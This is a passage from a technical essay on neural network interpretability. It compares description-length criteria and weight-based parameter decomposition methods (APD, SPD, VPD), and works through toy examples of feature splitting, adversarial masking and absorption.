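Fel and colleagues chose the error tolerance by degrading DINOv3's activations until its performance on three tasks suffered. Image classification and segmentation hardly suffered as long as about 80 percent of the variance remained, but depth estimation needed about 90 percent. With 80 percent as the target, blocks gave shorter descriptions than single directions at every dictionary width and sparsity they tried. The best block size was between two and four directions and shrank as the dictionary grew. In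 a separate measurement, blocks with room for up to 16 directions used about three on average. Because the two results agree, three is a credible average for this model, but different concepts can need different numbers of directions, and the results don't identify a single combination of width and block size as the network's own.

A circular feature helps explain why a block can have a shorter description than narrow latents. Suppose 32 narrow latents cover the circle, with one active at a time at a fixed strength. Identifying the active one takes 5 bits. A single block covering the plane could give the angle to the nearest of 32 positions, which also takes 5 bits and produces the same reconstruction. The total description is shorter for the block because it stores two directions, while the narrow latents need 32. The number 32 counts units in the narrow dictionary, but for the block it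 only sets the precision of the angle, which the analyst can increase without creating new units.

Fel and colleagues therefore treat the space a block spans as the unit and do not interpret the particular directions that training found within it.

### Could theory choose the code?

Kolmogorov complexity might seem to remove the dependence on a code. It measures a string $x$ by the length of the shortest program that prints it, in a general-purpose programming language. The *invariance theorem* states that for any two such languages $U$ and $V$ there is a constant $c_{UV}$ such that, for every string $x$,

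$$|K_U(x)-K_V(x)|\le c_{UV}.$$

The constant does not depend on $x$. It is roughly the length of an interpreter, written in one language, that runs programs written in the other.

The theorem doesn't limit how large the constant can be. An interpreter can easily be longer than 65,536 bits, the size of one dictionary entry in the first example, so the choice of language could decide whether a single latent is worth adding. Over 20 million tokens, the small dictionary gave a description about 5.5 billion bits shorter in total. A language with the large dictionary built in would save 8.6 billion bits, making the large dictionary's description the shorter one. Two teams that have both downloaded the same public dictionary are in much the same position as users of such a language, because neither has to send the dictionary to the other.

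The theorem also applies only to languages that can express any program. The codes researchers use are much more limited, and the difference in description length between two of them can grow with the data. For example, the ordered code uses about 214 more bits than necessary for every token with 50 active latents, so the total excess grows with the number of such tokens.

No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string, either. If one could, another short program could use it to find and print the first string whose shortest description exceeds a billion bits. That program would itself be a short description of the string, which is a contradiction. Researchers can show that a description is shorter than the known alternatives, but usually not that it is the shortest possible.

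A *prequential* code avoids sending a model. Instead, the sender and receiver both train the same model as the data arrive and use its predictions to compress what comes next. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* notes that the code's length then depends on the learning algorithm. Using such a code for a decomposition would replace the choice of how to encode a dictionary with a choice of how to train one.

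Description length is better suited to choosing a dictionary's size than its latents, because dictionaries with different latents can tie even when the code, the data and the tolerance are fixed. The formula $k\,(B+\log_2 m)$ depends on a dictionary's size and sparsity but not on its directions, so two SAEs that differ only in their seeds have the same length if their errors match, even if they share as few latents as the pairs that Paulo and Belrose compared. A code based on how often each latent is active would usually give them lengths that differ, perhaps by a few bits per token, but it would still give the same length to rotated coverings of an evenly filled circle.

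### What should the description be of?

Even a perfect code would leave a question that Bushnaq and colleagues raise about their own work. Bushnaq and colleagues distinguish three things that an analyst could describe briefly:

- the activations on each input, by listing the active latents and their strengths, as an SAE does;
- the weights needed on each input, by listing the important subcomponents and what they contain, as parameter decomposition does;
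- the computation on each input, meaning the steps that turn the input into the output.

They want the last of these, and say that shortening the description of the weights is only a proxy for it.

An earlier parameter decomposition method shows what describing the weights involves. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) gives an idealised description length for an input $x$, in which each component that $x$ uses costs

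$$\alpha\sum_l \operatorname{rank}(P_{c,l})+\log_2 C.$$

Here $P_{c,l}$ is the part of component $c$ that lies in weight matrix $l$, $C$ is the number of components, and $\alpha$ is the number of bits needed to describe one rank. The first term is the number of bits needed to describe the component's contents, and the second is the number needed to identify the component, like $\log_2 m$ for a latent.

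Rank can be a poor guide to how complicated a computation is. A layer that copies 4,096 numbers unchanged has the identity as its weight matrix. That matrix has rank 4,096, the highest possible for its size, even though "copy the input" describes the computation completely. A description of the activations would also be long, because it would have to specify the numbers being copied.

The opposite mismatch occurs when subcomponents interact, because a short list of them can leave out a complicated pattern of interactions that a description of the computation would have to include. For example, suppose two subcomponents contribute 3 and −2 to the input of the same ReLU neuron. Separately they would produce outputs of 3 and 0, but together they produce 1. Bushnaq and colleagues found preliminary signs that interactions in their language model are simpler than the worst case, but they call this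 evidence far from definitive.

They limit each subcomponent to rank one and add the frequency penalty. They justify the penalty partly by the number of bits needed to store a subcomponent precisely enough. They say they have no reason to think these choices are the best ones, and that it is still an open problem to find a principled, general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is. Without such a measure, a decomposition could be the unique minimum of their loss and still not be the simplest description of what the network does.

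Measuring the whole network doesn't solve this problem. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) extends MDL theory to neural networks, which violate one of its standard assumptions, and uses it to study how far a trained network can be compressed. This measurement describes the whole network with a number and doesn't divide it into parts.

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) looks for the least complex explanation that is faithful to the model up to a threshold the user sets. Researchers already have an exact description of the network, which is an advantage over scientists who must infer a model from noisy data. But explanations can include any statement that people can understand, so the paper treats their complexity as subjective, depending on the interpreter's goals, prior beliefs and computing ability. A reader who knows Fourier analysis may need one line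 to describe a circuit that does arithmetic with waves, while another reader needs several pages. The shortest explanation of the same network could therefore differ between them.

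## How do weight-based methods define a unit, and what stops it from being split?

Larger dictionaries let SAEs and transcoders split features. Parameter decomposition allows less freedom, because its parts must add up to the network's weights. Its developers expected this constraint to prevent feature splitting. But the parts of a disguised lookup table can also add up to the weights, so the developers now rely on a stricter condition. Their decomposition of a language model only partly meets it.

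### Four requirements

Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a network doesn't use all of its mechanisms on every input. If it did, it would have no separable parts to find. A piece of the weights can be idle on an input because it reads from a direction that the current activations don't contain, or because its output reaches a ReLU neuron that stays off. Deleting an idle piece leaves the output unchanged. They look for parts that meet four requirements:

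- The parts sum to the network's weights.
- The network needs as few of them as possible on any one input.
- Every set of parts that includes the needed ones is sufficient to compute the output.
- Each part is simple, meaning that it involves as little computation as possible.

The simplicity requirement rules out treating the whole network as one part. The requirement about sufficient sets rules out less obvious decompositions and is the main protection against splitting a unit.

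In weight-based methods, a unit is a mechanism, or step in the network's computation, rather than a property of the input. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* proposes defining features as the properties of the input that activate particular mechanisms. "Cat or car" would then be a feature only if the network had a mechanism dedicated to that combination.

### Fixing the number of active parts

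The same paper introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). Each part $P_c$ has an entry for every weight that the method decomposes, so it can span several layers. Training repeats three steps:

- Estimate from gradients how much each part affects the output on each input.
- Keep a fixed number of parts with the largest estimated effects, and leave out the rest.
- Adjust the kept parts so that together they reproduce the original output.

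One further loss term is the squared difference between the sum of all the parts and the original weights. Another encourages simplicity by penalising

$$\sum_{c\ \text{active}}\ \sum_{l,m}\lambda_{c,l,m}^{\,p},\qquad 0<p<1,$$

where the $\lambda_{c,l,m}$ are the singular values of part $c$ in weight matrix $l$. A matrix's rank is the number of its singular values that aren't zero, and for small $p$ the sum is close to that number.

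The researchers tested APD on toy networks with mechanisms they thought they knew. One network compresses five input features into two dimensions and then recovers them, using

$$\hat x=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx+b).$$

Each feature uses only its own column of $W$, so the natural mechanisms are five matrices that each contain one column and zeros elsewhere. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to divide a matrix, could return at most two parts here. APD found all five, and their columns pointed in nearly the right directions but were about 11 percent too short.

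A second toy network computed 100 functions of the form $x+\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ with only 50 neurons. APD found a part for each function, although some parts also contributed slightly to computing another function.

APD used a fixed number of active parts for each batch of inputs. When a batch contained fewer features than this number, training spread one function over several parts. On a real network, nobody would know the right number in advance.

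### Learning which parts are needed

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, removed the fixed number. Their method, SPD, divides each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents and trains a small network to predict the causal importance $g_c$ of each one on each input. The causal importance sets how far training may weaken the subcomponent. Its mask in the masked weights $W(m)$ is

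$$m_c=g_c+(1-g_c)\,r_c,\qquad 0\le r_c\le 1.$$

If $g_c=1$, the mask is always 1 and the subcomponent stays fully on. If $g_c=0$, the mask can be anything from 0 to 1. A causal importance of 0.95 allows a reduction of at most 5 percent.

SPD draws each $r_c$ at random and compares the masked network's output with the original:

$$L_{\text{random}}=\mathbb{E}_{r}\Big[D\big(f(x\mid W),\,f(x\mid W(m))\big)\Big],$$

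where $D$ measures the difference between two outputs. This loss alone would allow a useless solution in which every causal importance is 1 and nothing is ever masked. The importance penalty, $\sum_c|g_c|^p$, prevents this by pushing each causal importance down until further masking would damage the output.

Suppose two subcomponents contribute 5 and −5 to the same number. Removing both leaves the number unchanged, but removing only one changes it by 5. Both subcomponents therefore count as needed under random masks, but both could count as unneeded in a test that removes all the supposedly unneeded parts at once.

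SPD matched the known mechanisms more closely than APD. The table gives the average cosine similarity between learned and true columns, and the learned length as a share of the true length:

| Toy network | APD | SPD |
|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998, 89% | 1.000, 99% |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996, 94% | 1.000, 101% |

The results for the network with 100 functions are less clear. Both methods split the matrix leading into the neurons into one part per function. For the matrix leading out of them, APD found 100 parts, while SPD found 50 subcomponents that were all needed together, which makes them a single part of rank 50. In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues argue that APD's answer was wrong because the number of active parts was badly chosen. SPD did reproduce the original computation more cleanly. But they also say they had been unsure which answer to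 expect, so for this matrix the experiment didn't test either method against a known answer. Results for similar networks with two or three layers also varied with the seed.

### Searching for the worst masks

Random masks turned out to be too lenient for language models. When many small errors have random signs, they mostly cancel, so a decomposition can do well on average and still fail badly for particular masks. Bushnaq and colleagues found that decompositions trained with random masks alone had masks that made the output worse than random. Their 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), therefore adds a worst-case loss:

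$$L_{\text{adversarial}}=\max_{r}\ D\big(f(x\mid W),\,f(x\mid W(m))\big).$$

Finding the true maximum is impractical, so they approximate it by gradient ascent, which repeatedly changes $r$ in the direction that increases the error. During training they make three such changes at each step and carry the resulting values of $r$ over to the next. The remainder $\Delta$ has a mask too, and its causal importance is zero by definition. The full loss is

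$$L=\beta_1L_{\text{adversarial}}+\beta_2L_{\text{random}}+\beta_3L_{\text{importance}}+\beta_4L_{\text{frequency}}+\beta_5\lVert\Delta\rVert^2.$$

The frequency penalty deals with subcomponents that serve two unrelated purposes. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of subcomponents that did one job when the activations lay along the direction they read from and another when the activations pointed the opposite way. The importance penalty gives no reason to separate the two jobs, because one part or the other would still be needed on each of the same inputs. If a subcomponent has a causal importance of 1 on $n$ tokens of a batch and 0 on the rest, the frequency penalty is proportional to

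$$n\log_2(1+n).$$

This loss term is about 4,484 for one subcomponent needed on 500 tokens and about 3,986 in total for two subcomponents needed on 250 tokens each, so separating the jobs lowers the loss.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They divided 24 of its weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, leaving out the matrices that convert between tokens and activations. About 10,000 subcomponents remained in use, and on average 205 had a causal importance above zero on any one token. Random masks raised the prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.84, and keeping only the subcomponents with causal importance above zero raised it to 2.94. They could easily have improved the last figure by including it in the training loss, but they left it out because a decomposition can score well on it without capturing the computation.

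### Why adding up to the weights is not enough

The original argument against splitting relied on the requirement that the parts sum to the weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* considers a layer that performs a simple linear map on many dimensions. A transcoder could represent this map with ever more, ever narrower latents. The paper argues that APD would use a single part, because extra parts would stop the sum from matching the weights.

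The SPD paper tested this by inserting an identity matrix into the middle of the toy networks with superposition. SPD used two subcomponents for the two-dimensional identity, leaving the others near zero, and ten for the ten-dimensional one. These are the fewest possible for matrices of rank two and ten. APD didn't find the right mechanisms in these networks.

The result supports SPD, but Bushnaq and colleagues later gave an example in which the sum offers no protection. For every training input $x$, invent a part $\theta_x$ that gives the right output on $x$ by itself, and mark it as needed on $x$ and nowhere else. Then add one more part,

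$$\theta-\sum_x\theta_x,$$

and mark it as never needed. The parts add up to the weights $\theta$, the network needs only one of them on each input, and that part reproduces the output perfectly. Yet the decomposition is only a lookup table of the training data, and an analyst could write it down without examining how the network works.

The lookup table satisfies the sum requirement because the extra part absorbs any mismatch, but it fails the requirement about sufficient sets. Under that requirement, the extra part and the parts for other inputs must be harmless on $x$ in any combination. In the lookup table, switching on a few of them adds unrelated weights and ruins the output.

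Splitting one subcomponent into two equal halves doesn't help either. The network would need both halves whenever it needed the whole, so the importance penalty would double.

### Eight parts for a plane

The following example does not come from the papers. Suppose a layer maps every point of a plane to itself, so its map is the identity $I$. A correct decomposition has two rank-one parts, and most inputs need both. An alternative decomposition has eight parts $u_ju_j^{\top}$, where the $u_j$ are unit vectors spaced 22.5 degrees apart. Eight are enough to cover every orientation at this spacing, because $u_j$ and $-u_j$ give the same part. For each input, the alternative marks as needed only the part whose orientation is closest to the input's.

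On an input $x$ that lies along $u_1$, the part $u_1u_1^{\top}$ returns exactly $x$. The rival therefore appears to do the job with one part instead of two. But its parts add up to too much:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{8}u_ju_j^{\top}=4I,\qquad\text{so the remainder is}\qquad \Delta=I-4I=-3I.$$

With masks $m_j$ on the seven unneeded parts and $m_\Delta$ on the remainder, the output is

$$y=x+\sum_{j=2}^{8}m_j\,(u_j^{\top}x)\,u_j-3m_\Delta\,x.$$

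Together, the seven parts contribute $3x$ when they are fully on.

| Seven unneeded parts | Remainder | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | $x$ |
| On | On | $x$ |
| On | Off | $4x$ |
| Off | On | $-2x$ |

An analyst who tested only the first two rows would find no error. The average output under uniform random masks is also correct, because each mask has mean one half and the contributions of $\tfrac32x$ and $-\tfrac32x$ cancel on average.

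The individual outputs still vary widely. Each mask has a variance of $\tfrac1{12}$, so the seven parts add an average squared error of $\tfrac3{12}\lVert x\rVert^2$ and the remainder adds $\tfrac9{12}\lVert x\rVert^2$. The total, $\lVert x\rVert^2$, equals the error from always returning zero. Random masks can therefore expose this decomposition, and adversarial masks expose it more strongly because the worst masks give an error of $9\lVert x\rVert^2$.

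Finer splitting makes matters worse. With $n$ evenly spaced parts, the average squared error is

$$\frac{n(n-2)}{48}\,\lVert x\rVert^2,$$

which rises from $\lVert x\rVert^2$ for 8 parts to $20\lVert x\rVert^2$ for 32. When SAE latents covered a circle, by contrast, each further latent reduced the error. Shrinking the eight parts to a quarter of their size would remove the remainder, but one part would then return only a quarter of $x$, so the network would need all eight.

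APD's training would probably have worked against this decomposition too, because of the remainder rather than the sum. The remainder multiplies the input by −3, a larger effect than any of the eight parts has, so a gradient estimate would tend to select it as one of the active parts.

The argument assumes that reconstruction errors are weighted heavily enough relative to the importance penalty. The rival needs one fewer part per input, so it could still score better if the penalty were large enough.

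### How far the condition holds in a language model

To test their decomposition of the language model, Bushnaq and colleagues ran new searches for harmful masks, with more steps than in training. They measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original and masked models' predictions, which is zero when the two give the same probabilities for the next token:

| Search steps | Divergence from the original |
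|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that ignored its input and gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8, if the measure uses natural logarithms. After 160 steps the masked model is therefore much worse than such a model, even though the masks in this test affect only what the decomposition marks as not fully needed. The third requirement fails for some combinations, so the decomposition doesn't fully have the property that is supposed to rule out splitting.

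A decomposition tested with adversarial masks can still be far better than one that wasn't, as an example from Bushnaq and colleagues shows. After text such as "< u , v", the original model gives a closing angle bracket a probability of 0.547. Deleting certain attention subcomponents in the model's second layer lowers this to 0.015, so the prediction clearly depends on them. Bushnaq and colleagues then made the same deletion in a reduced version of the model, with only the subcomponents relevant to this prediction. When the other subcomponents were all switched off, the probability stayed near 1, as if the deleted ones didn't matter. When the others were given adversarial masks instead, it fell to 0.021, close to the result in the original model.

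The stricter test also leads to longer explanations. In a search for a small set of subcomponents that could predict the bracket with everything else off, 14 were enough, but this set failed completely under adversarial masks. A search that used adversarial masks, for the same bracket two tokens earlier, kept 162 subcomponents.

### Why not demand full robustness?

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a good decomposition could still fail against an unlimited search over masks. In theoretical models of superposition, a network can contain more circuits than neurons and use only a few on each input. The idle circuits still add a little interference, but it does no harm because its signs are random and it mostly cancels. An unlimited search could remove the idle circuits with negative interference and keep those with positive interference, so that the interference adds up instead of cancelling.

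Suppose that 10,000 idle circuits each add 0.001 or −0.001 to some number. Their total is typically about 0.1. If the masks remove all the negative contributions, about 5,000 positive ones remain and the total rises to about 5. To keep the output nearly the same under such masks, a decomposition would have to mark thousands of idle circuits as needed, and its description of the computation would no longer be short.

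They therefore keep each subcomponent's $r_c$ the same across all texts in a batch during evaluation. A mask that exploits accidental interference on one input is unlikely to work on many others, whereas a systematic fault should show up across the batch. They give the example of an engineer who wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology and would apply one mask to all inputs. That mask would be very unlikely to match the interference on an unrelated text.

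The defence explains only part of the results in the table, because the divergence reached 40.2 even with this restriction. The search could still adjust tens of thousands of numbers to fit one batch of 128 texts, so some of the damage may come from accidental interference. It could also come from systematic faults, and the table isn't enough to distinguish the two. Bushnaq and colleagues count the lack of robustness as a limitation and suspect that much more robustness is achievable.

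They have no fully satisfying rule for how much robustness to require. They suggest considering which ablations people might realistically perform, and on which inputs. This makes the criterion depend on the purpose, which is sensible for an engineer with a particular edit in mind. Anyone claiming that the units are canonical would have to include the number of search steps, the batch size and the tolerated divergence in the criterion, since, for example, one decomposition could do better after 20 steps and another after 320.

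### What the requirements leave undetermined

Even a perfectly robust decomposition can have ties over which subcomponents to mark as needed. Suppose a network outputs yes when a total reaches 1, and two subcomponents each contribute 1 to that total. Marking only the first as needed satisfies the requirement about sufficient sets, because the total reaches 1 whatever happens to the second. Marking only the second also satisfies it, with the same importance penalty. The SPD paper mentions the related complication that a network may compensate for the loss of a subcomponent that counts as causally important.

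The inserted identity matrix has a different kind of tie, much like the one in the earlier two-by-two example with a round cloud of inputs. For the similar rank-50 part in the network with 100 functions, Bushnaq and colleagues say the individual subcomponents needn't line up with anything, because they act together. The natural unit is then the group, so the analyst has to decide which subcomponents belong together.

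For VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues propose grouping subcomponents by a description length like APD's, with $k$ groups and a cost of $\alpha$ per rank. If two subcomponents are needed equally often, and a share $q$ of the tokens that need one also need the other, merging them lowers the total when

$$\alpha<\frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{\log_2k}{2}.$$

With 10,000 groups, subcomponents are merged if they coincide more than about 13 percent of the time at $\alpha=1$, or about 60 percent at $\alpha=10$. Bushnaq and colleagues didn't tune $\alpha$ carefully and mostly studied single subcomponents, which they found interpretable on their own. Because grouping happens after training, two subcomponents of one mechanism get separate masks during training, which makes the robustness test stricter than if the whole mechanism had a single mask.

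The methods also favour mechanisms that fit within one layer. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* acknowledges that rank is meaningful only relative to the network's layers. A network that spreads a computation over two layers may get a higher rank, and therefore a larger simplicity penalty, than one that does essentially the same computation in a single layer. SPD has a similar bias, because its importance penalty counts the subcomponents of every matrix separately.

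Whether a subcomponent is needed is partly a matter of degree. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that some subcomponents affect the output more than others, and that a shorter description leaves out more of the weak ones. They suggest replacing the single list of subcomponents for each input with a range of lists, from short and approximate to long and accurate. VPD produces only one list, and its length depends on how heavily the analyst weights the importance penalty against reconstruction errors.

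## Do component counts and penalties bring the splitting problem back?

An analyst who uses adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) still has to choose how many subcomponents to allow and how heavily to weight each penalty. An SAE's dictionary size strongly affected which latents it learned, but VPD is much less sensitive to the number of subcomponents. The penalties are more of a problem, because a network can have several decompositions that pass every ablation test, and then only the penalties determine which one VPD favors.

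### A count that stays flat

The main decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues allows up to 38,912 subcomponents. They repeated the training with half, twice and four times as many, and counted a subcomponent as live if it activated at least once per million tokens. All four runs had between 6,500 and 7,000 live subcomponents. Sparsity and reconstruction also hardly changed, so the larger runs did not keep the count low by becoming less accurate. By contrast, in transcoders with about 4,000 and 32,000 latents, nearly all the latents were live at both sizes, and a separate geometric comparison indicated that the larger dictionaries split features rather than adding new ones.

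The largest VPD run had room for more than 20 times as many subcomponents as it used. This is good evidence of saturation, meaning that beyond some size additional units stay unused. The SAEs that Leask and colleagues trained on GPT-2 showed no such limit.

The test is weaker evidence about whether individual units persist as capacity grows. Even the smallest run had room for 19,456 subcomponents, nearly three times as many as it used, so capacity didn't limit any of the runs. If the penalties favor splitting a mechanism into a limited number of pieces, all four runs could have split it the same way and ended with the same count. Equal counts also don't show that the runs found the same subcomponents.

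The count depends on what "live" means. For the main run, Bushnaq and colleagues also report 9,972 live subcomponents, counting those with a mean causal importance above one in a million. Causal importance is never more than 1, so each of these must have some importance on more than one token in a million. All 9,972 would therefore also count as live in the capacity test if any importance above zero counted as activating. The capacity test probably used a stricter definition of activating, such as the 0.1 cut-off that Bushnaq and colleagues use when measuring interpretability. If so, about 3,000 subcomponents are only ever weakly important, and the flat count doesn't show whether their number grows with capacity.

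Bushnaq and colleagues warn that very small activations make it hard to choose a cut-off between live and dead subcomponents. They recommend plotting each subcomponent's mean importance on a logarithmic scale, where a sharp drop usually separates the two groups.

### When the importance penalty is too strong

Splitting did appear in an earlier experiment, when the importance penalty was too strong. In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues varied this penalty on the toy network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons. At the setting they considered right, SPD used 50 subcomponents for the matrix leading out of the neurons. With a stronger penalty, it used roughly one subcomponent for each of the 100 functions, and many of these also had a small importance for other functions. Causal importances that should have been 1 were far below 1, and the reconstruction losses were high.

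A strong penalty can produce this result because the correct decomposition needs all 50 subcomponents on every input. A decomposition with one specialised subcomponent per function needs only about one, plus small contributions from others. It reconstructs the output badly, but its total loss is still lower if the penalty is large enough.

In later work, Bushnaq and colleagues trace most of this splitting to a training detail. SPD let causal importances fall slightly below zero, which made some masks negative, so they subtracted a subcomponent instead of removing it. VPD uses a straight-through estimator, which sets such values to exactly zero when computing the output but still passes a small gradient back through them so that a dead subcomponent can recover. They report that the splitting "largely disappears" with this change, but don't give the number of subcomponents that remained.

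The SPD paper argues that any penalty strength above zero would make the desired decomposition the best one if training were noiseless, arithmetic were exact and inactive mechanisms had no effect on the output. Networks with superposition don't meet the last condition, because their inactive mechanisms cause interference. In these networks, a stronger penalty marks more of the weak contributions as unneeded.

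Bushnaq and colleagues describe the weight on the importance penalty as one of the most sensitive settings when decomposing language models. If it is too high, the decomposition collapses and reconstructs the output poorly, and if it is too low, too many subcomponents are needed at once. An analyst can recognise either extreme from the losses, but a range of settings in between may be acceptable.

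### Circuits that share a part

The importance penalty can also leave unrelated circuits joined. Bushnaq and colleagues illustrate this with a theoretical construction called ping pong superposition, which fits 64 circuits into layers only 21 neurons wide. Only one circuit is active at a time, and each belongs to a group of eight with the same origin or target neurons. Each circuit's weights in a layer form a rank-one matrix. Because the circuits in a group share neurons, the sum of their eight matrices also has rank one.

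VPD could therefore represent a whole group with one subcomponent, which would be needed whenever any of the group's eight circuits was active. The importance penalty would be the same as for eight separate subcomponents, of which one is needed at a time, so it would not favour finding the 64 circuits.

The frequency penalty breaks the tie. For a batch of $N$ tokens it is

$$L_{\text{frequency}}=\frac1N\sum_c s_c\log_2(1+s_c),\qquad s_c=\sum_{t=1}^{N}|g_c(t)|^p,$$

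where $g_c(t)$ is the causal importance of subcomponent $c$ on token $t$. If every importance is 0 or 1, $s_c$ is the number of tokens that need the subcomponent. Suppose a group of ping pong circuits is active on 800 tokens, 100 for each circuit. Leaving out the factor $1/N$, the penalty is about 7,717 for one shared subcomponent and 5,327 for eight separate ones.

More generally, suppose a subcomponent is needed on $n$ tokens, and an analyst cuts it into pieces of which exactly one is needed on each of those tokens. If $q_i$ is the share of the tokens that need piece $i$, the saving is approximately

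$$n\Big(-\sum_i q_i\log_2 q_i\Big).$$

This is the number of bits needed to state which piece each token needs. Splitting a subcomponent needed on 500 tokens into two equally used pieces saves about 500 bits, while splitting off a tenth of its uses saves about 235. Once each piece is needed at most once in a batch, splitting further saves nothing. The point at which the savings stop therefore depends partly on the batch size, which was 32,768 tokens in the main run.

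### The argument from precision

Bushnaq and colleagues chose the form of this penalty mostly by trial and error, but they also give a theoretical motivation. Suppose an analyst stores each number in a subcomponent with $b$ bits. The rounding error $\delta$ is then proportional to $2^{-b}$. On each of the $n$ tokens that need the subcomponent, rounding changes the output by an amount proportional to $\delta^j$, for some whole number $j$. To keep the total change over the batch below a fixed limit, the analyst needs

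$$b\ \ge\ \frac1j\log_2 n+\text{constant}.$$

A frequently needed subcomponent therefore requires more precision. If the description of each token's computation includes the subcomponents it needs, part of the total length grows as $n\log_2 n$, like the penalty.

The argument depends on setting one error limit for the whole batch. If the analyst instead limited the error on each token that needs the subcomponent, the required precision wouldn't depend on $n$, and the logarithm would disappear. Both limits are reasonable, so the argument makes the penalty plausible but doesn't show that it is the right measure of simplicity.

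The number of units also depends on the weight of this penalty, even though it doesn't depend on capacity. Bushnaq and colleagues report that too low a weight tends to give fewer subcomponents, each with several unrelated roles. They suggest starting with half the weight of the importance penalty, the ratio they used in the main run.

### One mechanism or two?

The next three examples follow from the terms of the VPD loss but don't appear in any of the papers. A reader can check them by multiplying out the matrices.

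Suppose part of a layer writes the direction $u$ whenever it reads either of two perpendicular directions, $v_1$ for "cat" or $v_2$ for "car", and the two never occur together. It can be one subcomponent or two:

$$u(v_1+v_2)^{\top}=uv_1^{\top}+uv_2^{\top}.$$

On an input $av_1$, the piece $uv_1^{\top}$ returns $au$, the correct output. The piece $uv_2^{\top}$ returns zero whatever its mask is, so no choice of masks can reveal an error. The same holds with $v_1$ and $v_2$ swapped. Both decompositions sum exactly to the weights, and both need one subcomponent per token, so the importance penalty is the same for both.

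The frequency penalty is lower after the cut, as it is for a subcomponent with two jobs. If each input occurs on 250 tokens, the importance and frequency penalties, combined in the ratio used for the main run, total 2,742 for the whole and 2,493 for the two pieces.

Whether the network has a single mechanism for "cat or car" therefore depends on the frequency penalty. An engineer might prefer two pieces, because deleting one would stop the response to cats and leave the response to cars, while someone who wanted the shortest description might prefer one. The ping pong circuits have the same form as the "cat or car" case when they share target neurons. Within a single matrix, a penalty that separates these circuits will therefore also split a single mechanism that has several triggers.

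The preference for cutting disappears if the inputs cat and car occur together often enough, because both pieces are then needed on the shared tokens. With 500 tokens and the main run's weights, the threshold is about 9 percent of tokens. If the frequency penalty had a tenth of the importance penalty's weight, the threshold would be about 5 percent.

### How a general part can split

The inputs don't have to be perpendicular. In the earlier punctuation example, three marks had activations $p+s_1$, $p+s_2$ and $p+s_3$, where $p$ is a direction they share and the $s_i$ are specific to each mark. Let all four vectors have length 1 and be at right angles to one another. Suppose the layer contains the part $up^{\top}$, which reads only the shared direction and so treats all punctuation alike. Now define

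$$w_1=\tfrac13(p+2s_1-s_2-s_3),$$

and define $w_2$ and $w_3$ in the same way for the other marks. These directions add up to $p$, so

$$up^{\top}=uw_1^{\top}+uw_2^{\top}+uw_3^{\top}.$$

Each $w_i$ gives 1 on its own mark and 0 on the other two. The decomposition now has a comma unit, a full-stop unit and a semicolon unit, although the layer does not distinguish between the marks. It passes every ablation test on these inputs. The importance penalty is again the same, and the frequency penalty is lower for the three pieces. If each mark occurs on 100 tokens, the frequency penalty falls from 2,470 to 1,998.

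This is feature splitting, and the loss rewards it. Bushnaq and colleagues write that VPD avoids the problem "either in principle or in practice". Their theoretical argument holds for overlapping pieces, such as the eight parts for a plane, but it doesn't cover linearly independent inputs, such as the three punctuation marks.

Such cuts can produce only a limited number of pieces, because if each piece responds to its own input and outputs zero on all the others, the inputs must be linearly independent. A matrix that reads a 768-dimensional residual stream can therefore be split into at most 768 such pieces. Under superposition, thousands of features share those dimensions, so the pieces would also pick up interference from other tokens.

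Interference is worse when the specific directions are short. If each $s_i$ has length 0.3, its $w_i$ has length about 2.7 and picks up random noise 2.7 times as strongly as $p$ does. The reconstruction losses then favor keeping the general part whole. How the two pressures balance in a real model is an empirical question. We can't settle it with the capacity test, because these cuts would need only a limited number of places.

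The limit also means VPD can't always separate unrelated jobs. Some subcomponents seemed to do different jobs for activations pointing in opposite directions. If both sets of activations lie on a single line, no linear piece can respond to one set and not the other.

### Absorption in the weights

Parameter decomposition can also reproduce absorption. Suppose a general direction $p$ is present on 100 of 1,000 tokens and a perpendicular specific direction $s$ on 10 of those, each with a strength of 1. The layer responds to $p$ by writing $u$ and to $s$ by writing $z$. There are two ways to divide these weights:

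$$up^{\top}+zs^{\top}=u(p-s)^{\top}+(z+u)s^{\top}.$$

On tokens with $p$ alone, the general piece $u(p-s)^{\top}$ writes $u$ and the specific piece outputs zero. On tokens with both $p$ and $s$, the general piece outputs zero, because $(p-s)^{\top}(p+s)=0$, and the specific piece writes both $z$ and $u$. The general piece therefore has an exception exactly where the specific piece is active, as in the SAE where the latent for "starts with S" did not activate on the word *short*.

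| Decomposition | Importance penalty | Frequency penalty |
|---|---|---|
| $up^{\top}$ and $zs^{\top}$ | 110 | 700 |
| $u(p-s)^{\top}$ and $(z+u)s^{\top}$ | 100 | 620 |

Both penalties favour absorption, and no ablation mask reveals it.

If the strengths of the two directions vary independently, both pieces are needed on those 10 tokens and absorption no longer lowers the penalties. But then there is a continuous family of ties. For any number $t$,

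$$up^{\top}+zs^{\top}=u(p-ts)^{\top}+(z+tu)s^{\top},$$

and every choice of $t$ gives the same losses. A subcomponent that is needed on nearly every token could trade weights in this way with any other subcomponent of its matrix that stays silent when it isn't needed. Bushnaq and colleagues found one in the second layer's query matrix that was important on 96.7 percent of tokens. Real subcomponents are rarely completely silent, so interference may break some of these ties. A test like the one Chanin and colleagues used for first letters could show how much absorption occurs in practice.

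### Rotated parts and repeated runs

When a mechanism has several dimensions and its inputs spread evenly over all of them, the penalties don't choose its parts at all. In $r$ dimensions, any set of $r$ perpendicular unit vectors $q_i$ gives

$$I=\sum_{i=1}^{r}q_iq_i^{\top}.$$

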